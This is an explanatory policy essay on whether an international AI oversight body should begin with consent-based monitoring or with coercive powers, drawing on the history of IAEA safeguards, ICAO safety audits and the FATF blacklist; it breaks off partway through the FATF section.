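# Should an AI Oversight Body Begin with Monitoring or Coercive Powers?

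## What separates monitoring from coercive powers?

An AI oversight body watches over the states or companies that build advanced AI systems. Its founders must decide whether, in its first years, it may only observe them, as far as they agree, or may also compel and punish them.

Several governments faced this choice in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The 22 leaders who signed asked UN member states to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states once AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They did not mention any power to punish. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree within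 a year on a framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But the IAEA holds several powers of very different strength, and the comparison does not specify which of them an AI body should copy.

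A body's mandate is the set of tasks and powers its founders or members have given it. The monitored party is the state or company whose conduct the body observes. Monitoring is consent-based when the body gathers information only as far as the monitored party has agreed, and has no power to penalise it. Coercive powers are the authority to compel an act, or impose a penalty, without the target's agreement in that case. The words "in that case" matter most because states often agree to something in general but later resist a specific application of it.

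### The range of powers

Oversight bodies draw on roughly ten powers, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Power | What the body can do | Can the monitored party refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Receive what the party chooses to disclose | Yes |
| Compulsory reports | Demand specified information | No |
| Agreed visits | Send staff to a site on terms settled for that visit | Yes, each time |
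| Inspections on demand | Enter a site or examine a system when the body chooses | No, within limits set in advance |
| Published findings | Tell other members or the public what it found | Not unless it kept a right to object |
| Referral | Pass a finding of non-compliance to another body that can impose penalties | No |
| Loss of benefits | Withdraw aid, supplies or membership rights | No |
| Fines | Charge money for a breach | No, though a court may review the fine |
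| Binding orders | Require the party to act or to stop | No, though a court may review the order |
| Force | Stop an activity or seize equipment by physical means | Only by resisting |

The order is rough, and the right-hand column does not always follow it. A compulsory report ranks low because it reveals only what the party writes down, but the party has no right to withhold it. An agreed visit can reveal much more, but the host can cancel it. No single point in the list therefore separates monitoring from coercion, so founders have to check whether the party can refuse each power.

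Political scientists have a similar scale for delegation, in which states give an institution a task or decision to handle on their behalf. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) puts a forum for negotiations at the bottom of the scale and binding regulations with central enforcement at the top. Confidential monitoring is two steps above the bottom, and monitoring with publicity is one step above that. Publicity ranks higher because a published record works as an implicit sanction on states that want others to trust them. A body that can publish over a party's objection therefore already has a mild coercive power, even if it can do nothing else.

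A single verb can separate the lowest two powers. Under Article VIII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, each member "should" share information it judges helpful, but "shall" share all scientific information developed with the Agency's assistance.

Most recent AI commitments are at the weak end of the range. On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. The text names nobody outside the signatories to judge what is appropriate or sensitive. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026)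 reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the commitments lack teeth. The text supports the complaint, since it gives nobody a new power to demand a report, enter a laboratory or penalise a breach.

### Consent to join and consent to each act

A state consents to join a treaty by ratifying it, and it may or may not keep a right to consent to each later act under the treaty. International law treats the consent to join as lasting. Under the principle *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept), as Abbott and colleagues explain, a state may not disregard a binding commitment because its preferences have changed.

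Iran is the plainest current case. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Iran’s Nuclear Program* that Iran ratified the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. That treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections that guard against diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Iran therefore has a legal duty to declare all its nuclear material and activities and let inspectors verify them, as PBS explains in *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran*. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that runs the Agency between its annual conferences, found Iran in non-compliance. The Board did not need Iran's agreement to that finding because Iran had already consented to safeguards by ratifying the treaty.

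A state can also consent to inspections at some sites and not others. Saudi Arabia has accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens its declared nuclear facilities to inspection. It has not signed the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice. A US–Saudi text that the IAEA's board approved in November 2026 fills part of the gap, as The Times of Israel reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief*. Inspectors may go anywhere on a covered site with 24 hours' warning, or two hours' warning if they are already there. Saudi Arabia has given up the right to decide on each visit within the covered sites but kept it everywhere else.

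A state's consent to a power supports that power's legitimacy, and one could argue that it makes the power non-coercive. Consent is less useful to a founder who wants to predict behaviour, which depends on whether the state can refuse on the day the inspectors arrive. Consent can also lapse, so treaty-based coercion lasts only as long as the state would rather bear it than leave. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and each state judges that for itself. Iran agreed to implement the Additional Protocol under a 2015 deal with major powers and stopped doing so in 2021.

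### Why compelled access is coercive

Compelled access is a legal right to obtain information or enter a site, which the monitored party may not refuse. Inspectors use it to monitor and punish nobody, but it is still coercive because it overrides a refusal and the party loses time, secrecy and control over what outsiders see. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute protects against the loss of secrecy by forbidding staff to disclose industrial secrets. An AI developer would have similar worries about unreleased research and about its models' weights, the numerical values produced by training, which anyone with access could copy.

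Article XII of the same Statute gives inspectors unusually broad access. They "shall have access at all times" to all places and data, and to any person whose job involves safeguarded material, as far as their checks require. The state may send officials to accompany them, but the officials may not delay the work. However, the clause applies only to the Agency's own projects and to arrangements where the parties have asked for safeguards, so even this strong access depends on an earlier request.

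Verification means using independent evidence to check whether a party's declarations are true and its commitments kept. Compulsion matters to verification because a host who agrees to a visit can choose the day and prepare the rooms. Inspectors who can enter without the host's consent have a better chance of finding what the host left out of its declaration. The September call's phrase "enable verification" covers both agreed and compelled access. If it came to mean access against a developer's wishes, the new institution would hold a coercive power from the start, even if its mandate included no penalties. Governments have yet to negotiate this point, and the call creates no agency and no mandatory testing regime, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

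A right of access does not give a monitoring body the means to use it. The IAEA, for example, has no force of its own to get inspectors into a site. The Congressional Research Service reports that the agency has been unable to carry out safeguards work at the Iranian facilities that the United States and Israel attacked in June 2025. It has done almost no safeguards work anywhere in Iran since the two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026.

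### States, companies and the source of the penalty

A national law binds the companies within its reach whether or not they agreed to it. Companies do not ratify treaties, and they can consent to a national law only by choosing to do business in the country. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a reported safeguard bypass. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. The proposals now under discussion would not give an international body the power to issue such an order to a company.

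International bodies mostly oversee states and reach companies through them. The Paris declaration follows this pattern. Companies signed it alongside governments, but the safety standards it mentions are those of "competent national authorities", which still oversee the developers. An international body could therefore be voluntary for governments but compulsory for companies, if states freely agreed to pass laws that force developers to admit inspectors.

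Bodies also differ in whether they impose penalties themselves. When IAEA inspectors report non-compliance, the Board calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still fails to act, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and call for the return of materials, and the Agency can suspend the state's membership rights. Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, in *IAEA safeguards sanctions*, observe that the safeguards system's specific sanctions are all nuclear. Such sanctions can do little to a state that receives no assistance. Heavier sanctions come from the Security Council. In their statement *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), Britain, France, Germany and the United States reminded the Board that the Council had reimposed six resolutions on Iran. Every UN member must implement these resolutions, which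 include a binding demand that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment.

Referral, the step between the finding and the penalty, is also political. Under the Statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance. Yet the June 2025 finding did not send Iran's case to the Council; that took a separate resolution in September 2026, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto action in the Council, voted against it. Non-compliance findings are also rare. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna disarmament research centre, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance up to that year.

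Four institutions illustrate how these features combine:

- The IAEA can inspect states that have accepted safeguards, and it refers breaches to the Security Council because its own penalties are slight.
- The Financial Stability Board, a forum of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, stays near the weak end, with peer reviews and published recommendations that have no legal force.
- The World Trade Organization (WTO) stands higher, since it rules on disputes between states and can authorise the injured state to withdraw trade concessions of equivalent value, though it levies no penalty itself.
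- The European Commission's AI Office oversees companies, and through it the Commission can demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and fine the providers.

### What a starting mandate may affect

The powers in a founding text may influence who joins, what the body learns and what powers it can later gain.

Abbott and colleagues observe that when states contest the norms and guard their autonomy, they often choose softer arrangements because they would not accept harder ones. But soft terms do not guarantee that states will join. Neither the United States nor China signed the September call at its launch or the text in Paris, although neither document could have forced them to do anything.

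An oversight body's powers can increase or reduce the information it receives. When a state limits access, as in the Saudi text, inspectors learn about declared sites but have no right to look for others. The power to punish can also reduce what a body learns, because a party that expects a penalty has a reason to volunteer less.

The effect on later powers is the hardest to judge. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) studied 76 international organisations between 1950 and 2010. It describes an organisation's basic set-up (its membership, the breadth of its tasks and how fully its contract specifies its purpose) as "sticky", and argues that this set-up strongly affects the organisation's authority over its members. In this theory, organisations with a narrow task and a wide membership tend to have tightly specified contracts. An AI body open to every UN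 member and confined to frontier models would be one of these.

Precise wording may itself limit an oversight body. Bradley and Kelley point out in *The Concept of International Delegation* that precision is a mark of strong legalisation but may be a mark of weak delegation, because an exact rule leaves the institution less to decide. A vague clause can let the institution expand its role, which is one reason cautious governments ask for exact ones.

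Founding terms do not determine everything that follows, though. The 1985 ozone convention was binding but mostly general, and states added precise rules two years later in the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, the whaling regime's level of legalisation stayed largely constant. Abbott and colleagues cite both cases and take no position on whether international rules tend to harden over time.

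## How did nuclear inspectors gain wider access?

The IAEA, which Støre offered as a comparison for an AI body, began work in 1957. Its Statute's articles on inspections and breaches have not changed since, yet its inspectors can now enter far more places. Most of this added access came from new agreements that states signed, and some came from a broader reading of agreements already in force. Inspectors have also lost access, most completely in North Korea and Iran.

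### Broad rights over few sites, 1957–1970

Article XII of the Statute gave the Agency powers that later agreements did not repeat in full. The Agency could approve the design of a nuclear plant and a state's method of separating plutonium from spent fuel. It could also require the state to deposit surplus plutonium with the Agency.

These powers, like the inspectors' right of access, applied only to Agency projects and to activities that states had chosen to put under safeguards. The founders expected the Agency to become a major supplier of nuclear material and states to accept inspection in return. Few states asked the Agency for material. The United States and other exporters sold reactors and fuel directly to their customers and often did the checking themselves. The Agency's first safeguards case came in 1959, when Japan obtained three tonnes of natural uranium through the Agency for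 a research reactor.

From the start, the IAEA Statute also provided for responses to a breach, including a report to the Security Council. Article III added a general duty to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence. The Agency could therefore report to the Council four years before its Board approved a standard procedure for inspecting a reactor.

That procedure appeared in 1961 as INFCIRC/26 (short for "information circular"). It covered only small reactors until the Board extended it to large ones in 1964. A fuller document, INFCIRC/66, replaced it in 1965, and revisions in 1966 and 1968 added fuel reprocessing and fabrication plants. Sites with more nuclear material were subject to more routine inspections, and inspectors had a right of access to the largest reactors at all times. Neither document bound a state until the state signed an agreement applying the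 rules to a particular reactor or shipment.

Under INFCIRC/66-type agreements, a state's basic commitment is to accept safeguards on "specified facilities or materials", according to a 1989 IAEA comparison. A state could therefore open one reactor to inspectors and run another beside it that they had no right to see. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a Canadian-supplied reactor that was under no IAEA safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this type.

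### All nuclear material, 1970–1990

Countries once accepted safeguards in order to receive nuclear supplies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, made safeguards a duty for all members except the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, which were allowed to keep them. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2023) quotes Article III, under which every other member accepts safeguards "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the Agency. A government consented to the duty when it joined the treaty and to the exact terms when it signed the safeguards agreement.

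In 1971 the Board approved a model for those agreements, known as INFCIRC/153. The text, published in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), opens with the state agreeing to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it controls them. According to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), such a comprehensive agreement gives the Agency the right and the obligation to verify that the state's declarations are correct and complete, with nothing left out.

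States accepted this wider coverage in exchange for less intrusion at each site. West Germany and Japan had growing civil nuclear industries. They feared inspectors would disrupt their plants and pass commercial secrets to competitors in the nuclear-weapon states, whose plants the treaty exempted from inspection. INFCIRC/153 therefore confined routine inspections to "strategic points", the places in a plant where inspectors can measure material as it enters, moves or leaves. It also capped the time inspectors could spend at each facility.

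The model agreement left one exception to those limits. If the Agency considers a state's information inadequate, paragraph 73 lets it make a special inspection, which can cover information and places the state has not declared. The Congressional Research Service sets out the procedure. The Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, decides that an inspection is needed and must then consult the government at once. If the government objects, the dispute goes to arbitration or another agreed process, but the Board can declare the matter urgent and call on the state to act before the dispute is resolved. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the Security Council. A determined government can therefore keep inspectors out at every stage and face consequences only if the Council acts.

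### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq was an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement. During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Elsewhere in the same complex, and at sites Iraq had not declared, engineers were developing ways to enrich uranium for weapons by raising its share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors who kept to the strategic points saw none of this work.

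Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered after the country's defeat in the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council made access for inspectors a condition of the ceasefire, and the IAEA began inspections alongside the UN Special Commission, a new body with far stronger powers. That June, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying calutrons, electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The IAEA's Board found Iraq in non-compliance the following month, the first such finding against any state.

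Iraq's case exposed gaps in both law and practice. Iraq's agreement had covered all its nuclear material from the start, and the Agency could have asked for a special inspection. But it had never used that right to enter an undeclared site, and it had no regular way to learn where to look. Inspectors who check only declared material can confirm that none is missing while a state builds up undeclared material nearby.

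Part of the problem lay in practice, so the Board could fix that part without a new treaty. In 1992 it reaffirmed the Agency's right to make special inspections at undeclared places. According to 1991 IAEA documents quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Agency could use this right when it had "plausible information" of undeclared material or facilities that the state had failed to explain. The Agency also began to use satellite images and other intelligence from its members. These changes expanded the Agency's mandate through interpretation, and states that had signed in the 1970s had no separate vote on them.

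One reform from the same year did need each state's agreement. Under the old rule, a government had to send the design of a new plant 180 days before nuclear material entered it. The revised rule, called modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as the government decides to build. The rule is part of the subsidiary arrangements that the Agency negotiates with each state, and Iran did not accept it until 2003.

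### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990. The Agency's analysis of samples from the Yongbyon nuclear centre indicated that North Korea had done so several times. American satellite images also showed two sites there that seemed to hold undeclared waste, from which inspectors could have worked out how much plutonium the country had made.

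In February 1993 Director General Hans Blix asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea called them military and refused. The Board looked at the satellite images, backed Blix and set a deadline of one month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which any member may do on three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, so the formal procedure had worked as its drafters intended.

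The Council did not enforce the demand. In May it adopted a resolution calling on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its agreement, but it imposed no sanctions, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but still kept the inspectors away from the two sites. In June 1994 the Board imposed its own penalty by suspending most technical assistance, and North Korea responded by leaving the Agency.

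The United States then negotiated a settlement outside the Agency. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but questions about past plutonium production had to wait until work on the new reactors was well advanced. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003, and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Council imposed its first nuclear sanctions on the country only after the test, more than 13 years after the Board's first referral.

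The monitoring worked in this episode, though some accounts describe it as a monitoring failure. A few samples and accounting checks exposed a false declaration within months of the first inspections, but the Agency lacked the power to act on what it had found.

### The 1997 Additional Protocol

The cases of Iraq and North Korea convinced most governments that inspectors needed routine access to find undeclared activity without the confrontation of a special inspection. In 1995 the Agency separated the proposed reforms it could carry out under existing agreements from those that needed new legal authority. Existing agreements allowed inspectors to swab surfaces for traces of uranium at places already open to them, but they needed new authority to visit other places. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol to provide that authority.

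A state that accepts the Protocol must declare much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at the same short notice that the Saudi text of November 2026 sets for a smaller group of sites. They may also ask to take environmental samples at locations the state never declared.

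Popular accounts often miss the Protocol's limits. It does not restore the 1957 Statute's access "at all times to all places". The Agency may not use it to check a state's declarations mechanically or systematically, and needs a reason for many of its visits. A government can also arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment to keep its design secret.

The Protocol is also voluntary. The NPT obliges members to accept safeguards, but most had already met that duty with an INFCIRC/153 agreement, and several governments opposed any claim that the treaty required more. More than 140 states have since brought a protocol into force, while Brazil and Egypt have long declined to. In a state without one, the Agency must still verify that no undeclared material exists, but the Congressional Research Service quotes the Agency's admission that its tools for doing so "are limited". A breach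 of the Protocol goes to the same Board and Security Council as any other breach of safeguards.

### Iran's case reaches the Security Council

In August 2002 an exile group revealed nuclear facilities that Iran had not reported, and inspectors visited them the next February. They then documented years of undeclared uranium imports, enrichment experiments and plutonium separation. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and apply the Additional Protocol. In exchange, the Congressional Research Service reports, the IAEA Board did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran signed the Protocol that December but never ratified it, so inspectors' widest access depended on a voluntary commitment that Iran could withdraw.

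The suspension broke down in August 2005. In September the Board found Iran in non-compliance but gave it more time. After Iran announced that it would resume centrifuge research, the Board referred it to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. Two days later Iran announced that it would stop applying the Protocol. Inspectors kept access to declared sites but lost the right to look beyond them.

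The Board had asked Iran to do several things that no treaty required, such as suspending enrichment and giving inspectors access to military workshops. The Security Council turned those requests into obligations. Its first resolution, in July 2006, required Iran to suspend enrichment under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind all members in matters of peace and security. Four of the five resolutions that followed by 2010 imposed sanctions. Iran kept enriching, and in 2007 it stopped following the early-design rule. It later used that decision to justify not disclosing Fordow, an enrichment plant, until September 2009.

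The nuclear deal of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), brought the widest access yet. Iran agreed with six powers to cap its enrichment, apply the Protocol again, accept online enrichment monitors, and allow cameras in its centrifuge workshops. In return, the Council ended its earlier sanctions in January 2016. The Congressional Research Service notes that official reports showed Iran complying with the deal until July 2019, more than a year after the United States left it and restored its own sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring, and the Agency has never recovered the lost record of how many centrifuges Iran made.

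Iran often cut access or expanded its programme soon after the Board criticised it. After a critical resolution in June 2022, it had the Agency remove cameras installed under the JCPOA, and after another in November 2024, it announced that it would start up many advanced centrifuges. On the day the Board found it non-compliant in June 2025, Iran announced a new enrichment plant. The timing supports the worry that pressure reduces the information a monitor receives. But the loss of JCPOA monitoring came after the American withdrawal from the deal, and larger losses came later, after armed attacks, so the Board's resolutions explain only part of the decline.

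### How UN sanctions returned in 2025

The 2015 deal included a mechanism, known as snapback, to prevent Russia or China from using a veto to protect Iran. Any participant in the deal could notify the Security Council of serious non-performance by Iran. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions relief in place. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single Western government could restore the sanctions even if Russia and China objected.

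Only a participant in the deal could use the snapback mechanism. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and the Council's president replied that its letter had no legal effect. Britain, France and Germany, which had remained in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. The Council did not adopt a draft to continue the sanctions relief or a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deadline. The sanctions returned on 27 September, a few weeks before the mechanism was due to expire.

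Iran, Russia and China reject the result. In a joint letter summarised by the Congressional Research Service, they argued that the three European states had broken the deal themselves and so could not invoke it. The dispute has practical effects because governments carry out the sanctions. Snapback could restore a legal duty to do so without Russia's or China's consent, but it could not make either government comply. In September 2026, both countries opposed reviving the UN committee that oversees the sanctions, as *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reported.

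### Inspectors lose sight of Iran's uranium

The inspectors had already left Iran by September 2025. They withdrew for their own safety after Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. The two sides agreed on procedures for a return in Cairo on 9 September, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, blaming snapback and another resolution that the Board had passed against it that day. Before the attacks, the Agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to an IAEA measure cited in The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

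In June 2026, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in principle to end the war that had begun in February, and IAEA chief Rafael Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The report was for non-compliance that predated the war, as Iran had never explained uranium traces at undeclared sites.

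Iran's ambassador told the IAEA Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026). *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, who called the Board's referral of Iran to the Council "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any action. The Council met on the subject on 27 October, but it had to vote on the agenda first. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) gives the count as 11 to 2, with Russia and China opposed and two members abstaining. Russia and China could not veto that procedural vote, but they could veto new sanctions.

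By late November, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The four Western powers told the Board that no technical obstacle remained and accused Iran of "stonewalling". A few days earlier, the Agency had softened its own request and asked for "incremental steps", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

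On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the Agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). But Grossi had told the Board in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities (IAEA, 2025), though he addressed his call for restraint to all parties. Iran still has an unconditional legal duty to admit inspectors, but its government has set conditions that neither the Agency nor the Council has been able to remove.

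### Did the IAEA begin weak and become strong?

People who want an AI body to start with monitoring can cite the IAEA as an institution that began weak and grew strong, and its history partly supports them. Its inspections began with one Japanese reactor project. In 2025, inspectors worked at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, and the Agency could draw safeguards conclusions for 179 states, according to figures that Grossi gave the Council and A News reported. Almost all of those states let inspectors in without being threatened.

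The Agency, however, had considerable formal powers from the start. Governments had rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy with punishments that no veto could block. But the Statute they accepted instead still gave inspectors stronger rights at a covered site than the Additional Protocol does today. Over the next 40 years, the Agency's coverage grew as more states agreed to open more of their nuclear industry. They agreed in stages and, as North Korea and Iran showed, could withdraw their consent.

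The power to punish hardly grew. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006 and again in 2026 under the same article of the Statute. Sanctions followed within the year after the 2006 referral because all five permanent members supported them. In 2026, two permanent members voted against the referral itself, and by the end of November the Council had imposed no new measures. The outcomes differed because of relations among the great powers, which no reform of the inspectorate could have changed.

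Snapback is the one case in which states made punishment more automatic, and it applied to a single country that also gained from the deal. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* proposes that the Council decide in advance that any state that fails to correct its non-compliance must suspend enrichment and plutonium separation. The Council has not adopted this rule. Founders of an AI body can therefore cite the IAEA as evidence that access may widen over decades, especially after a hidden programme is discovered, but they would need a different precedent to support the hope that a monitoring body will later gain its own power to impose penalties.

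## How did other institutions move from consent to enforcement?

The IAEA still depends on the Security Council for any heavy penalty. Six other institutions, which deal with air safety, money laundering, trade, human rights, chemical weapons and peacekeeping, also first relied on states' consent, and enforcement later became stronger. In some, members rewrote a treaty or outvoted the objectors. In others, the institution stayed weak and individual members imposed the penalties. All six were chosen because enforcement grew stronger, so they show how such a change can happen but not how often it does.

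### Air safety: compulsory audits and national bans

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency that sets safety standards for international flying under the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its 36-member Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states objects. A state that does not want to comply may notify ICAO of a "difference". ICAO has no authority to enforce its standards, as David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz note in the aviation chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies on what existing institutions can teach AI policy. For half a century, ICAO also had no regular programme for checking compliance.

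The pressure for change came largely from the United States. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The crash raised questions about how US regulators supervised foreign airlines. In 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether foreign governments held their airlines to ICAO's standards, and in 1994 it began publishing the results. Two-thirds of the first authorities it assessed had deficiencies, according to the FAA's policy statement in the Federal Register (2022).

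ICAO then began its own audits, but only in states that asked for them. Warwick, who covered the ICAO Assembly for Flight International in 1998, reported that 85 of the 185 members had asked for an audit and that ICAO had completed 70. In October 1998 the Assembly made audits compulsory for every member from January 1999. According to ICAO's Council president, Assad Kotaite, members did not vote, because nobody objected.

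Kotaite presented the programme as help. "I do not like sanctions," he told Warwick, arguing that a boycott would not make a country's airspace safe. But ICAO could now publish the results of an audit after six months, which gave it a mild means of enforcement. Members were wary of this, and FlightGlobal reported that they agreed the audits should be used only for safety, so that nobody could exploit them for commercial gain.

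ICAO's members did this without amending the Chicago Convention. The Assembly passed a resolution, and each state signed a memorandum of understanding with ICAO on how the audits would work. The audits were therefore less compulsory than their name suggests. ICAO's *Transition to a Comprehensive Systems Approach for Audits* (2004) includes a draft resolution that "urges" states to accept audit missions "as much as practicable". The memorandum does oblige a state to answer ICAO's requests for information. If the state fails to answer, ICAO can record a finding against it or, where flights are at immediate risk, declare a "Significant Safety Concern" and send the details to all other members.

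At first the audits covered crew licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO extended them to all safety-related parts of its rules. By January 2025 it had carried out audit work in 187 of its 193 member states. It audits the government authorities that supervise aviation, never the airlines.

National regulators impose the penalties. If the FAA finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, that country's airlines may not add flights to the United States, and US airlines may not sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight codes. Mexico was under these restrictions from May 2021 to September 2023, though its airlines could keep their existing routes. The FAA may reassess a country because of negative ICAO findings. Since 2022, it has also frozen a country's services at their current level as soon as it gives notice of a reassessment, so the penalty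 can begin before the FAA reaches a verdict.

The EU goes further and bans airlines. Its *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) created a common list of banned carriers, first published in 2006. If a government supervises its airlines badly enough, the European Commission can ban all of them, regardless of their individual records. KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026) reports that 154 airlines were banned in November 2026, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight.

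By 2022, 90% of the countries with an FAA rating met ICAO's standards, up from one-third. The FAA treats this rise as broad evidence that its ratings work, but the two figures cover different groups of countries. Since 2013, the FAA has removed countries from its list after some years without flights to the United States, codeshares or much contact with the FAA. A country that fails its assessment cannot start new flights, so it is more likely to drop off the list. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing countries that failed.

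The European record is also mixed. The European Commission says governments under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. But Kyrgyzstan's airlines left the list only in June 2026, after 20 years of what the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) calls progress in safety oversight. Russia has not yielded. In 2022 the EU listed Russian airlines that were flying foreign-owned aircraft without valid safety certificates, and 22 carriers certified in Russia were still banned in June 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. EU sanctions had already closed European airspace to them, so the listing had little further effect on them.

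### Money laundering: a blacklist without a treaty

The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to coordinate action against money laundering. It has no founding treaty. In 1990 it issued 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks should identify their customers, and its members then reviewed each other's laws. A member that did badly faced criticism from its peers and, in a few cases, a public warning. In early 2000 the FATF threatened to suspend Austria unless it abolished anonymous savings accounts, and Austria agreed.

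Peer review could not cover states outside the group. As members tightened their own rules, their finance ministries worried that criminals would move money through offshore centres that had never accepted the recommendations. The FATF therefore drew up 25 criteria for judging other jurisdictions. According to FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative*, review groups collected each jurisdiction's laws, drafted a report, asked the jurisdiction for comments and met its officials. The members then decided together whether to list it.

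On 22 June 2000 the FATF named 15 "non-cooperative" jurisdictions, including the Bahamas, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama and Russia. None was a member at the time, so none had agreed to the standard or the review. US Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers called the list a "landmark step" (Summers 2000, *Statement by Treasury Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Regarding FATF Announcement*).

The list itself imposed no penalty, but some members soon did. On 12 July the US Treasury issued advisories against all 15 jurisdictions, and two other G7 countries did the same (Zagaris, 2000, *3 G-7 Countries Issue Financial Advisories*). In such an advisory, a government tells banks to examine any transaction with the named jurisdiction more closely, which makes business there slower and more expensive. The FATF also warned that jurisdictions that did nothing could face collective countermeasures, ranging from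 compulsory reporting of transactions to a complete ban on them (Global Policy Forum).

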